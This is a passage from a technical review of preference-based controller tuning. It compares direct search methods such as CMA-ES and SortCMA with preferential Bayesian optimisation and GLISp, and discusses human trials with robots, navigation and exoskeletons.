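On a simulated cart that balances a pole, this version needed far fewer answers than versions that asked about every pair, and it performed at least as well. The answers came from the task's own reward function. The method uses more runs so that it can ask for fewer judgements, so it suits simulations that take little compute. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* applies a similar approach to model predictive control, and either chooses among existing pairs or generates new ones from varied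 starting conditions.

Old answers can also mislead the search if the judge's preferences change. Martin and Collins see an advantage in CMA-ES largely discarding information from earlier generations, because a person learning to walk in an exoskeleton may come to want different settings. A direct search can reuse a little of that information with few extra comparisons by keeping a champion, the best candidate so far. After each generation, the judge compares the champion with the new winner, and the better of the two becomes the champion. Over 15 generations this takes 14 comparisons, the same number as SortCMA's final selection, and the search can stop at any time with a controller the judge has already chosen.

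### Handing near-ties to a rule

In later generations, SortCMA's users left nearly half of the comparisons to a simple rule. If that share applies to the last seven navigation generations, the rule saves about 90 of the 390 judgements, though Keselman and colleagues did not measure whether it made the task less tiring. The rule may also detect small differences in safety that a viewer would miss, because in the navigation task it was a hand-written loss that combined six measures, including whether the robot reached its goal and how close it came to pedestrians.

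The rule's small decisions can add up to a noticeably worse gain. In the scalar system from before, suppose that the judge's latent cost J is lowest near K = −0.4 and that she can't see differences in J below 0.2. In those cases a rule picks the gain with the smaller final error, which is always the more negative one. An accept-or-reject search with steps of 0.1 then moves from −0.4 to −0.5, −0.6 and −0.7, because each step raises J by less than 0.2. It stops at −0.7, where J is 5.79 instead of 5.43. The judge would have noticed that difference, but the search never compares −0.7 with −0.4. Smaller steps make the drift worse: with steps of 0.05, the search reaches −1.15, where J is a third above its minimum.

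Breaking ties with a coin toss would not bias the search, and neither would giving tied candidates equal weights, as Wang and Lu's approach suggests. Keeping a champion also offers some protection if the judge occasionally compares the current candidate with one from several generations earlier. The tie-breaking rule also complicates the evaluation of SortCMA. Keselman and colleagues compared SortCMA with a search that minimised the same navigation loss directly, so the loss affected both results.

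### When to stop

In SortCMA the user stops when satisfied, which was often early. In one navigation scene, the robot learned to follow the crowd and wait before crossing within three generations (33 runs and about 78 comparisons). The other three scenes took seven generations (77 runs and about 182 comparisons). The full budget of 165 runs was more than twice what any of these scenes took, and the later generations also had the most near-ties.

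How long to continue depends on how much the last improvements matter. In Martin and Collins's simulations, the search came within 20% of the minimum cost with nearly all measuring times, but with the shortest it often failed to get within 5% and stay there. An engineer who is satisfied with 20% can therefore use quick judgements throughout.

There is little evidence on how results change with the total budget. Of the five studies of CMA-ES in this section, only Wang and Lu's used several budgets, and it did not involve comparisons. The other four, including both that used preferences, report one budget for each problem. Progress curves provide some of the missing evidence. The default settings of CMA-ES don't depend on when the search will end, so the result after ten generations of a longer run is what a ten-generation budget would have produced. But the curves don't show which batch size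 or first step would have been best for that shorter budget.

When the cost is unknown, the clearest sign that progress has ended is that the champion keeps beating new winners. If new winners beat it 80% of the time, it will survive two challenges in a row only 4% of the time. Once the search has levelled off, the champion survives each challenge about half the time, so it takes six generations on average to survive two in a row. Waiting for three in a row would take 14 generations on average, almost all of SortCMA's navigation budget.

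## When does a learned model of the preferences beat direct search?

Preferential Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate model to all the judge's answers and uses it to pick the next pair to compare. With a budget of 30 or 40 answers, it could do much better than direct search, as long as the model is roughly right.

### From wins and losses to an estimated utility

Coutinho, Castillo and Reis, in *Human-in-the-loop controller tuning using Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, applied the method to process control in 2024. It treats the utility as a function of the parameters, U(θ), and takes five steps:

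1. The program starts from a Gaussian process prior, under which the utilities of any set of controllers are jointly Gaussian. The covariance between θ and θ′ is exp(−½ Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ′)²/ℓᵢ²), so similar settings should have similar utilities. The length scale ℓᵢ is roughly how far parameter i must move before the utility can change much.
2. It assumes the probit link Φ(Δ/(√2·s)), in which s measures the judge's error.
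3. It multiplies the prior by the probability of all the answers so far. The result, the posterior, isn't Gaussian, so the program approximates it with a Gaussian centred on its peak (the Laplace approximation) or with random samples. It also re-estimates ℓ and s.
4. It picks the pair with the highest value of an acquisition function, a formula for how useful a question would be.
5. The system runs under both settings, the judge answers, and the program goes back to step 3. At the end it returns the setting with the highest estimated utility.

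Coutinho and colleagues use an acquisition function called the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO. This is the average of max{U(θ₁), U(θ₂)} over the posterior. Let m₁ and m₂ be the estimated utilities, D their difference m₁ − m₂, and w the standard deviation of U(θ₁) − U(θ₂). With a Gaussian posterior,

EUBO = m₂ + D·Φ(D/w) + w·φ(D/w)

where φ is the standard normal density. The value is high when at least one of the two settings looks good, and also when their difference is very uncertain.

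Take the scalar system again, with a prior variance of 1, a length scale of 0.4 and s² = 0.1. The judge has given one answer, that K = −0.4 is better than K = 0. Before it, the estimated utility was zero everywhere. Afterwards it is 0.32 at K = −0.4 and −0.32 at K = 0, and it peaks at 0.45 near K = −0.6, which nobody has tried. The answer suggests that utility rises as K falls, and the smooth prior carries that slope a little beyond the tested gains. Some possible next questions have these values:

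| Next pair | Estimated utilities | w | EUBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 and 0 (again) | 0.32 and −0.32 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| −0.6 and −0.4 | 0.45 and 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| −0.6 and −1.4 | 0.45 and 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.77 |

For the last pair, the three terms of the formula are 0.034, 0.261 and 0.471. EUBO therefore pairs the most promising gain with −1.4, which is far from anything tested. The true cost at −1.4 is 8.34, so the judge would probably reject it, but her answer would make the search less likely to go further in that direction.

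### Does the choice of question matter?

Another acquisition function rewards a pair for narrowing down where the best controller lies. Thatte, Duan and Geyer (2017), in *A Sample-Efficient Black-Box Optimizer to Train Policies...*, call their version predictive entropy search with preferences. The program draws 12 utility functions from the posterior and finds the best θ of each. It then maximises

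H(answer) − average over the 12 optima of H(answer, given that optimum)

where H is entropy. The winning pair is one whose outcome is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the optimum were known. Whichever way the judge answers, some of the 12 candidates become less plausible.

Thatte and colleagues compared entropy search with random pairs and with expected improvement, an older rule from numerical Bayesian optimisation. They ran 20 trials per problem with a simulated judge that could make mistakes. On random functions of two to four parameters, entropy search came significantly closer to the optimum than either alternative, though the advantage took longer to appear with more parameters. With five parameters, it did no better than random pairs after 100 questions. On a simulated walker with three parameters, its median regret was about a tenth of that of the other two methods.

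They suspect that 12 samples are too few in five dimensions. They also changed the length scale of the test functions with the number of parameters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. They think expected improvement did badly because it treats each comparison as if it returned a utility value. It often proposes comparing two similar settings and ignores how hard that is.

In a pilot study, seven able-bodied people wore a powered prosthetic leg and tuned three of its parameters, with 50 comparisons per method. They rated the final settings from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 4.0 for entropy search, 3.5 for random pairs and 3.1 for expected improvement. The median was 4 for both entropy search and random pairs.

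Coutinho and colleagues tested EUBO on a simulated process with a two-parameter proportional-integral controller. The judge was an expert who wanted a fast, stable response with minimal overshoot and moderate control action. Each trial began with 10 runs and 30 comparisons among them, followed by 10 EUBO questions, each comparing two new runs. The expert then chose between the final EUBO controller, one found from random pairs, and one from a method that trades off tracking error against control effort. He preferred the EUBO controller in three of five trials. With half as many runs and 15 comparisons, he preferred it in all five.

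If the three methods were equally good, EUBO would win at least three of five trials 21% of the time and all five 0.4% of the time. Most of the evidence for EUBO therefore comes from the smaller budget. This makes some sense, because random questions work about as well once there are enough of them to cover two parameters.

However, these experiments compare ways of choosing questions. Coutinho and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to the random pairs, and Thatte and colleagues appear to have done so too, so neither study shows that a model with well-chosen questions beats a search without a model.

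### Fitting the answers as inequalities

GLISp, which Bemporad and Piga introduced, also fits a surrogate to every answer, but it doesn't use probabilities. Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020), in *Preference-based MPC calibration*, used it to tune model predictive control, which plans over a short forecast, applies the first input and then plans again. After ten random settings, GLISp repeats the following:

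1. It fits a surrogate cost Ĵ(θ) = Σ bₖ·ψ(θ, θₖ). Each ψ is a radial basis function, whose value depends only on the distance between θ and the tested setting θₖ.
2. It chooses the weights bₖ so that Ĵ(winner) ≤ Ĵ(loser) − t for every answer, where t is a small tolerance. If the answers can't all hold at once, it allows violations at a price proportional to their size. A small penalty on the squared weights makes the solution unique.
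3. It proposes the θ that minimises Ĵ(θ)/R − 0.3·z(θ), where R is the range of Ĵ over the tested settings. The exploration term z is zero at every tested setting and grows with distance from them, levelling off far away.
4. It runs the new setting, and the judge compares it with the best one so far.

Each GLISp comparison after the first adds only one new setting, so 50 runs yield 49 comparisons, whereas EUBO usually compares two new settings. However, GLISp's exploration term z depends only on where the tested settings lie, so GLISp explores in the same way whether the judge's answers near a setting were consistent or contradictory.

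The first case study was a simulated chemical reactor. The controller had to bring the concentration of a reactant from 8.56 to 2 kgmol/m³ within two days, without large swings in the coolant temperature. GLISp tuned the sampling time, the length of the forecast and the weight on input changes. The paper's first author made the comparisons. After 50 runs the best setting had a sampling time of 0.31 hours and a forecast of 26 steps.

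Zhu and colleagues also wrote a numerical score and gave a related optimiser 50 runs to minimise it. This gave a sampling time of 0.25 hours, again with 26 steps, and similar performance. But they needed several rounds of trial and error to make the score match the judge's preferences, and the 50 runs don't include that work. This supports using comparisons instead of a numerical score. It is weak evidence on how GLISp compares with other ways of using comparisons, because there was one search, one judge and no random baseline.

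In the second study, a simulated car had to keep its lane and overtake a slower vehicle. GLISp tuned five parameters, again with 50 runs and 49 comparisons, and the judge found the result satisfactory. Zhu and colleagues had also tried to write a score for this task but failed, so they had nothing to compare the result with.

### Trials that fail

Some settings make the car hit the other vehicle, or need more time to compute an input than the sampling time allows. GLISp learns about such failures only through lost comparisons. In *C-GLISp*, Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021) also had the user label each run as feasible or not and satisfactory or not. The method estimates the probability of each positive label at an untested θ by averaging the labels of tested settings, weighted towards nearby ones. It then adds a penalty to the acquisition function where a negative label is likely. The penalty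 shrinks if the estimates predict the existing labels badly.

The method was tested 100 times on each of three two-parameter functions with hidden constraints, and compared with GLISp and with preferential Bayesian optimisation using expected improvement. A simulated judge gave error-free answers.

| Benchmark | Feasible final settings: C-GLISp | GLISp | Bayesian | Feasible and within 5% of the optimum: C-GLISp | GLISp | Bayesian |
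|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint | 100 | 100 | 91 | 69 | 67 | 39 |
| Small feasible region | 96 | 66 | 33 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| Feasible and satisfactory regions | 96 | 82 | 74 | 43 | 56 | 13 |

C-GLISp rarely ends with an infeasible controller, but when the feasible region is small it never gets close to the best one. GLISp gets closer, but it doesn't always find the feasible region. Which is better depends on how serious a failure would be. The Bayesian methods' weak results may be partly due to their acquisition function, expected improvement, which also did badly for Thatte and colleagues. In their September 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no comparison between GLISp and the more recent Bayesian methods.

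Learning a model of the preferences does not make the trial runs safe, because the judge labels a run only after it has happened and the initial settings are random. Stenger and colleagues describe a separate family of methods, safe Bayesian optimisation, that tries a setting only if a confidence bound puts it within the safety limits. These methods need one setting that is known to be safe and a numerical measure of danger, such as reactor temperature. A judge's comparisons supply neither, so a sensor would have to measure danger while the person judges quality. The safety guarantee also depends on the model. Engineers usually set the width of the bound by rule of thumb, and the review by Stenger and colleagues cites safety violations caused by badly chosen model settings.

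Comparisons make crashes easier to handle in one respect, because a judge only has to say that the crashed run lost. An optimiser that works with costs needs a number for that run, and an extreme one can spoil the fit of a smooth surrogate. If both runs crashed, Zhu and colleagues suggest preferring the one that lasted longer.

C-GLISp went through the driving task too, with the same judge and the same budget:

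| Parameter | Allowed range | GLISp | C-GLISp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling time (s) | 0.085 to 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Forecast length (steps) | 10 to 30 | 16 | 23 |
| Control horizon, as a share of the forecast | 0.1 to 1 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Log weight on speed changes | −5 to 3 | 0.26 | −0.32 |
| Log weight on steering changes | −5 to 3 | 0.92 | −3.71 |

The steering weights are far apart. The second study had slightly different criteria, which may explain some of the gap. Apart from that, either many settings produce about equally good driving or at least one search had not finished after 50 runs. Running each search several times would have shown which.

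### Starting from scores

In March 2026 Theiner and colleagues combined a passenger's comparisons with scores from a simulation. Their more successful model writes the passenger's utility as a sum,

U(θ) = g(θ) + c(θ)

where g is a Gaussian process fitted to the scores and c is a correction learned from comparisons. The probability that the passenger prefers θ₁ is the probit formula with the difference in g + c on top, and the uncertainty about g goes into the denominator. Comparisons therefore count for less where the scores are unreliable. Their other model treats the scores and the utility as two correlated functions and has to learn the correlation from the data, which made its results less consistent.

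The task was to tune five weights in a car's trajectory planner, covering acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The score measured how well a trajectory matched the speeds of a range of human drivers. A simulated passenger preferred whichever trajectory was closer to one particular driver's. After 100 scored simulations and no comparisons, both models recommended weights about as good as those ordinary preferential Bayesian optimisation reached after 10 to 15 comparisons. That saved 20 to 30 runs with a passenger in the car, and the passenger saw fewer bad settings.

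The size of the saving depends on how good the score is, and here it had the same form as the passenger's hidden utility, since both measured agreement with recorded speeds. A real passenger may also care about the distance to a lorry. Part of the benefit doesn't need a joint model, because CMA-ES could start its mean at the best simulated weights and then continue with comparisons. Theiner and colleagues didn't start the preference-only method this way, so the five trials don't show how much the model itself contributed.

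### Learning what the controller should optimise

All of these surrogates describe utility as a function of θ. Krupa and colleagues learn a cost for the trajectory itself and hand it to the predictive controller as its objective. In November 2025 they used the quadratic cost

C(τ) = Σ (xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ)

on a system of three masses joined by springs, with six states and two inputs. The matrices Q and R contain 24 free numbers. Fitting them is ordinary logistic classification. The program assumes a Bradley–Terry judge with latent cost C and β = 1, and adjusts Q and R to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. This took under three seconds on a laptop, even with 1,000 answers.

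The experiments used two simulated judges. One used a hidden quadratic cost, which the model could match exactly. The other preferred the trajectory that settled sooner and broke ties by the smaller peak input, which no quadratic cost can represent.

| Comparisons | Quadratic judge: average cost above that of the judge's own objective | Settling-time judge: median steps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 83% | 10 |
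| 20 | 36% | 16 |
| 100 | 23% | 9 |
| 400 | 4% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 8 |

If the cost function has the right form, the learned model nearly recovers the judge's objective from a few hundred answers. When the form was wrong, learning from 20 answers made the controller slower than random weights did, although the model's accuracy on new answers rose from 83% to 91%. Using 1,000 answers brought only a modest gain.

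The small budgets also leave out the comparisons used to select a model. For the quadratic judge, at least, Krupa and colleagues trained 20 models for each budget and kept the one that best predicted 500 further answers, so the model "from 20 comparisons" used 520. A user without those extra answers would have to pick one of the 20 models some other way.

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, the follow-up from May 2026, tries to reduce the number of answers by choosing pairs more carefully. One strategy scores each pair in a pool by

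(uncertainty of the answer) × (distance from pairs already labelled + distance between the two trajectories)

The last term is there because the model's predictions are always uncertain for two nearly identical trajectories, yet comparing them adds almost no information. The other strategy makes new pairs by running the latest controller and an earlier one from a starting state unlike those already used. Both strategies compare only trajectories with the same starting state, since a run that starts closer to the target would otherwise be preferred for that reason alone.

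With the settling-time judge, 20 random pairs and 20 chosen ones gave a controller about as good as one trained on 300 pairs. From 200 new starting states, the judge preferred the pool-based controller 101 times and the one from generated pairs 98 times. Random choice did worse with the same number of answers. But after every question the program trained two versions of the model and kept the one with the shorter worst-case settling time, which a person's answers wouldn't provide. The paper acknowledges that the user would instead have to compare the two controllers at each step. That would add at least 20 comparisons to the 40, still far fewer than 300.

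The predictive controller can stay within its explicit limits even when the learned objective is wrong, because it enforces limits on states and inputs separately from that objective, to the extent that its forecast is accurate. But Krupa and colleagues point out that an arbitrary learned objective doesn't guarantee stability.

### How the two families compare

A learned model usually beats direct search only when there are few parameters. A Gaussian process learns mostly about settings within a length scale or so of the tested ones. If the length scale is half of each parameter's range, five parameters give 32 regions to learn about and 12 give 4,096. The method of Thatte and colleagues lost its advantage at five parameters, and Dennler and colleagues found that choosing questions for information gain helped with 4 or 8 features but not with 16 or 32. Direct searches have tuned 35 camera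 settings and much larger neural networks, though some needed more answers than a person could give. The form of the model also matters. Krupa and colleagues fitted 24 numbers without much trouble because they assumed a quadratic cost, so each answer gave information about all 24.

Pooling answers helps when the judge makes mistakes. Answers about neighbouring settings support or contradict one another, so a Gaussian process can correct for a wrong answer without repeating the question, whereas an accept-or-reject search acts on the wrong answer immediately. GLISp is also partly vulnerable to wrong answers because it returns the setting that has survived every comparison. If the best setting appears in run 30 of 50 and the judge errs 5% of the time, that setting has only a 36% chance of surviving the other 20 comparisons. For noisy costs, Stenger and colleagues recommend returning the tested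 setting with the best model prediction, and the same should work for preferences.

A judge's lapses of attention harm the probit model more than they harm CMA-ES. With s² = 0.1 and a utility difference of 2, the probit model assigns a wrong answer a probability of about four in a million. One careless click on such a pair therefore distorts the fitted utility or raises the estimated noise for all comparisons. In CMA-ES, the same click spoils part of one generation's ranking. Adding a small constant lapse rate to the probit model's link function would reduce its sensitivity to such clicks.

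Computing time matters little when the user takes longer to answer a question than the model takes to choose it. Entropy search took about five seconds per question, which is tolerable when the user has to walk for 20 seconds to answer. The computing time of an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of settings, so it is trivial for a few dozen settings but impractical for the tens of thousands of runs in some simulated experiments. Direct search adds almost no computing time, however many settings it tries.

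A surrogate method also needs a range for every parameter. In the one-answer example, EUBO rises to 0.79 as the second gain moves further away, and it is nearly the same at K = −2 as at K = −11, where the true cost is 122. Only the range keeps the program from trying K = 2, which makes the error grow by 30% a step. But a range that is too narrow determines the result. Both driving searches ended at the shortest sampling time allowed, and one also ended at the smallest control horizon. A direct search needs a starting point and a step size instead, which is easier for an engineer who already has a working controller and wants to improve it.

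Wrong assumptions about the utility do the most damage when the model has to generalise from them. Under the usual prior, the utility is about equally smooth everywhere, but a small change in a gain can make a stable system unstable. When outcomes vary between runs, the model treats the variation as judge error and tends to favour whichever controller wins more often, even if its mean utility is lower. It also can't represent the cycle among controllers A, B and C. Direct search has trouble with varying outcomes and cycles too, but it needs the comparisons to make sense only near its current position. However, it may settle in a local optimum, which a surrogate with a good exploration term has some chance of leaving.

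Stenger and colleagues report that, with numerical costs, Bayesian optimisation needs fewer runs than other black-box methods, including CMA-ES, in synthetic tests, machine learning and control. This advantage may not carry over to preferences. If correct comparisons replace the scores, CMA-ES works just as well but needs extra judgements to sort the candidates, whereas Bayesian optimisation loses the sizes of the differences, which its surrogate would otherwise use. But sorting 11 candidates takes about 26 answers, while GLISp needs one answer per run and EUBO needs one per two runs. The learned model may therefore keep its advantage when judgements are scarce, but lose some of it when runs are scarce.

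No study described in this section compares a preference model with an evolution strategy using the same judge and the same budget, and the review's discussion of preferential methods doesn't cite one. For now, the case for a model is strongest with up to about four parameters, trustworthy ranges for them, and a few dozen answers. Direct search is the safer choice with ten or more parameters and no good score or cost structure to build on, though that judgement is based more on how the methods work than on any direct comparison.

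## What happened when real people made the comparisons?

Most trials with real judges are small, and each tests a search method, an interface and a person at once. A 2022 trial by Hindemith and colleagues comes closest to separating the three. People taught a robot by either rating or comparing its movements, and the researchers then reran the same algorithms with a camera in place of the people.

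### Stars or pairs for a robot that plays cup-and-ball

Thirty people with little experience of robots each taught Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 m tall, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The 50 parameters shaped the motion of five joints in its right arm, and every session started from the same demonstration, which missed the cup. One group of 15 gave each movement one to five stars. After every ten movements, the search moved to their average, weighted toward the higher-rated ones. The other group watched two movements at a time and picked the better one, and the search used the paired rule. A session ended after five hits in a row or 80 movements.

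Learning was faster with pairwise comparisons than with star ratings. The first hit came at movement 19 on average, compared with movement 36 for star ratings, and 30% of all movements hit the cup, compared with 18%. Both differences were statistically significant. Eight people in the star group never got five hits in a row, compared with three in the pairwise group. Sessions took about seven minutes in both groups.

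Questionnaires on enjoyment, workload, usability and the robot's character showed no significant differences between the two groups. People who compared pairs rated the robot's success slightly lower, at 3.7 out of 5 against 4.2, though that gap could easily be due to chance. Each person used only one method, so nobody could tell whether theirs was the faster or slower one. The robot learned the skill for all but one person in each group.

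The two groups also used different search algorithms, so the advantage might have had nothing to do with the judges. To check, Hindemith and colleagues set up two webcams that measured the distance between ball and cup as the ball fell past the rim. The star algorithm received this distance as a cost, and the paired rule moved to whichever movement had the shorter distance. They ran each algorithm 30 times:

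| | Stars, people | Pairs, people | Ratings, camera | Pairs, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement at which the first hit came | 36.0 | 18.9 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Share of movements that hit | 18% | 30% | 25% | 19% |

With the camera, the rating algorithm had a significantly higher share of hits than the comparison algorithm, and both got their first hits at about the same time. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that pairs had the advantage with people because people were much better at comparing than at rating.

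The table supports part of this. When people replaced the camera, results improved for pairs and worsened for ratings. Given the published spreads, each change is only 1.3 to 2.2 standard errors, so none is convincing alone. The overall reversal is better supported, at 2.3 standard errors for the first hit and 2.9 for the share of hits.

The reason for the loss is less clear. The camera gave the rating algorithm exact distances, while people had to rate ten movements on only five levels, so some of the loss may come from the coarse scale rather than poor judgement. Rounding the camera's distances to five levels would have tested this. The 30 extra runs, at 23 minutes each, would have taken about 12 hours.

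It is also odd that people did better than the camera with pairs. This may be chance, or people may have noticed something that the distance leaves out. Two of them said they also considered the momentum of the swing. People could replay movements, and those who compared pairs did so more often, but replays did not correlate significantly with faster learning. For a task like this one, the results favour pairs over five-star ratings, but they don't show whether pairs would also beat a finer rating scale.

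### Do users notice a better search?

Dennler and colleagues tested CMA-ES-IG, their clustered version of CMA-ES, with 14 people aged 19 to 32, recruited at a university. The participants taught a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught Blossom, a small table-top robot, to express happiness, sadness and anger with gestures. So that they could compare search methods, each person used a different one for each object and again for each emotion, in random order and without knowing the methods' names.

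The participants ranked three trajectories at a time. Dennler and colleagues also let them keep a favourite on screen, because a pilot study had shown that people needed to look back at earlier trajectories. After using each method, the participants rated how much the robot had adapted to them and how easy it was to teach. After every three methods, they ranked the methods, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst.

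| Average score | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot adapted | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Easy to teach | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Rank points | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

CMA-ES-IG scored significantly higher than plain CMA-ES and information gain on adaptation and in the final ranking. It was also significantly easier to use than plain CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain. The paper gives the rating scale as 0 to 8 in one place and 1 to 7 in another, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores themselves.

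People ranked information gain last, although it had been the most accurate in simulations with four features, the number used for the arm. They may have disliked its mediocre queries, which don't improve as its estimate does. But all three measures are self-reports about the teaching. Dennler and colleagues didn't test whether people ended up with the handover or gesture they wanted, so the most popular method may not have been the best for teaching the robot.

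CMA-ES-IG's ratings differed from its rivals' by about half a standard deviation or less, while its rankings differed by more than one. A forced ranking can make a small preference look large if most people share it. It is useful for finding out which method people prefer, but it gives little indication of how much they would mind using another.

### Collisions that the judges could not see

In their 2023 navigation study, Keselman and colleagues did the tuning themselves and had other people judge the results. They tuned a simulated robot's path through a crowd separately for each of four scenes. They compared four sets of parameters: the simulator's defaults, the result of minimising a hand-written loss, the result of a reward learned from comparisons, and the result of SortCMA. To tune the last two, they wrote down a goal for each scene and picked whichever of two runs came closer to it.

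The researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed the answers of the 113 who had passed the basic checks and watched every video to the end. Another 27 had skipped some endings, and their ratings differed significantly from the other raters'.

The raters first watched one robot at a time, in videos that marked collisions with pedestrians, and rated how competent it seemed and how wary they were of it. SortCMA's robot had the best ratings in two scenes, Hotel and Univ, and was within one standard error of another method at the top in Zara and ETH. Then the raters watched all four robots together and ranked them by how they thought robots should move. This time the videos did not mark collisions, to make them easier to watch. The table gives the share of raters who ranked SortCMA's robot above each alternative:

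| Scene | Above hand-written loss | Above defaults | Above learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 45% | 77% | 87% |
| Zara | 68% | 81% | 91% |
| Univ | 27% | 31% | 55% |
| ETH | 27% | 19% | 64% |

The hand-written loss beat SortCMA by 73% to 27% in both Univ and ETH, and even the default settings did better there. The goals for those scenes were to "navigate safely through the crowd" and "use the inner lane without hitting people". The simulator normally marks collisions in its videos, so whoever did the tuning could see them. The people who ranked the robots could not credit a robot for avoiding a collision that the video did not show, and they may have preferred one that took a more direct path.

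The missing marks probably explain much of the reversal, but the second part also asked a different question, showed the robots side by side and used rankings instead of ratings. Ranking alone does not put SortCMA at a disadvantage, since SortCMA clearly won the ranking in Zara, where all four methods had similar ratings. Showing the same ranking videos with and without the marks would isolate their effect.

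If the clips hide contact, the judge's answers can't steer the tuning search away from it, no matter how many she gives or how careful she is.

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2020) ran into a similar problem in *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference*, while tuning a robot to deliver drinks in a café. Three robotics researchers and two designers compared simulated runs, but found it hard to tell how fast the robot was moving or how close it came to obstacles. The team therefore displayed the speed, the shortest estimated time to a collision and several running scores next to each run. However, a judge who sees scores may start to follow them, which would bring back some of the hand-written objective that comparisons were meant to replace.

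The search used 100 comparisons in total to tune seven parameters, including the speed limit and the penalty for coming too close to people. The same five people then compared the result with random settings and preferred it 27 times out of 30. They also preferred it 28 times out of 30 in videos of a real robot in a real café, which did not show the scores. So displaying the scores had not led to behaviour that people liked only for its scores. However, random settings are easy to beat, and neither test included competently hand-tuned settings.

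Another limitation of the navigation study by Keselman and colleagues is that SortCMA is meant to satisfy the person guiding the search, while the survey measured whether strangers liked the result. They acknowledge that the tuned preferences did not match those of the raters. A fairer test of personal tuning would have each rater tune a robot and then compare it, without knowing which is which, with robots tuned by other people or by a formula.

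### Walking robots and exoskeletons

Someone standing next to a robot can notice things that a video leaves out. *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences* (Csomay-Shanklin, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) used operators' in-person judgments to tune two bipedal robots: AMBER-3M, which moves only in a vertical plane, and Cassie, which is larger and walks freely in three dimensions. The operators listened for harsh noise and watched for violent impacts, drifting and unnatural movement. After about a minute with each set of gains, the operator said whether it was better than the previous one and rated it "very bad", "neutral" or "very good". The search fitted a preference model to these answers, as did the searches in the exoskeleton trials described below.

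AMBER-3M had six gains with four or five possible values each, or 8,000 combinations. None of the first settings let it walk unaided. After 50 trials and an hour, the search had found three settings that gave stable walking and that the operator called very good. Cassie had 12 gains with eight values each, or nearly 69 billion combinations, and took 100 trials and two hours. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues ran the Cassie experiment twice, once with an expert and once with a novice, and the robot's walking noticeably improved. The setting with the highest final estimated utility matched the walking that the user liked most. It also followed the planned motion more closely than a poor early setting did.

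A preference model could not be expected to handle twelve parameters well from so few answers. The search made this feasible by modelling only the settings already tried and those on a line through the current best. The novice also relied on an expert, who had chosen the range of every gain, fixed the gains that the search did not tune and supplied the walking patterns. The trials did not compare the method with random settings, CMA-ES or an hour of manual tuning, so they show that it can work but not that it works better than the alternatives.

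People who compare gaits while wearing an exoskeleton feel the controller's effects directly. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) asked people wearing the Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs, to compare gaits and suggest improvements. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) extended the approach to six gait parameters and tested it on six able-bodied people.

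Suggestions give the search more information per trial, but they are less reliable. In *POLAR*, a software toolbox that grew out of these experiments, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) give the example of a wearer who asks for a faster gait and then finds it uncomfortable. They recommend treating suggestions as noisier than comparisons, and labels such as "very good" as noisier still. Their view of labels is based on earlier research about numerical scores, not on measurements from these trials.

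More recent trials have used very few comparisons. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) reports a trial in which eight healthy people walked on a treadmill wearing a device that helps the hip bend and straighten. Six features set the strength and timing of the help. For each comparison, the wearer walked for 20 seconds with one setting, 5 seconds without help and 20 seconds with another setting. After 12 comparisons, the search returned its estimate of the wearer's favorite setting.

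In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also tuned six parameters of a hip exoskeleton, using 20 comparisons. They report that the search reached the settings users preferred with 90.7% validation accuracy. People used about 15% less energy with the tuned device than when walking unassisted. That reduction includes the benefit of wearing the device as well as tuning it, so we can't tell from it how much the comparisons contributed.

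The trials that fitted a preference model differ widely in the number of comparisons and in what counted as success. The prosthetic-leg study by Thatte and colleagues is included for reference:

| Trial | Parameters | Comparisons per search | Comparisons per parameter | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramella and colleagues, hip exoskeleton | 6 | 12 | 2 | preferred to an altered version |
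| Liu and colleagues, hip exoskeleton | 6 | 20 | 3 | user preference, energy use |
| Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, AMBER-3M | 6 | 49 | 8 | stable walking without help |
| Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, Cassie | 12 | 99 | 8 | operator's preference, tracking, robustness |
| Choi and colleagues, café robot | 7 | 100 | 14 | preferred to random settings |
| Thatte and colleagues, prosthetic leg | 3 | 50 | 17 | rating from 1 to 5 |

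Two comparisons per parameter may be enough to find a comfortable setting, but they can't locate the best one precisely. It's also hard to tell from these trials how many comparisons a search needs, because in most of them the researchers chose the number in advance.

### Fatigue, drifting standards and disagreement

Concern about fatigue shaped the design of these trials, but their results include little about it. Liu and colleagues give fatigue as a main reason for using few comparisons. Ramella and colleagues used a pilot study to find walking times short enough that people would neither tire nor forget the first option. In the cup-and-ball trial, people reported a low workload, about 2 on a scale of 5, but they had worked for only seven minutes. The Cassie sessions lasted two hours and would have been a better test, but Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues don't report whether the operators'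 answers became less reliable over time.

Most of the evidence on inconsistent answers is self-reported. Ten of the 15 people who compared cup-and-ball movements thought they had made mistakes. Three said the movements were too similar, and six were unsure or found them hard to judge. Nine people in the star-rating group also admitted to mistakes, so comparing movements didn't make people feel more certain than rating them. Repeating some questions with the options in the opposite order would have measured inconsistency directly.

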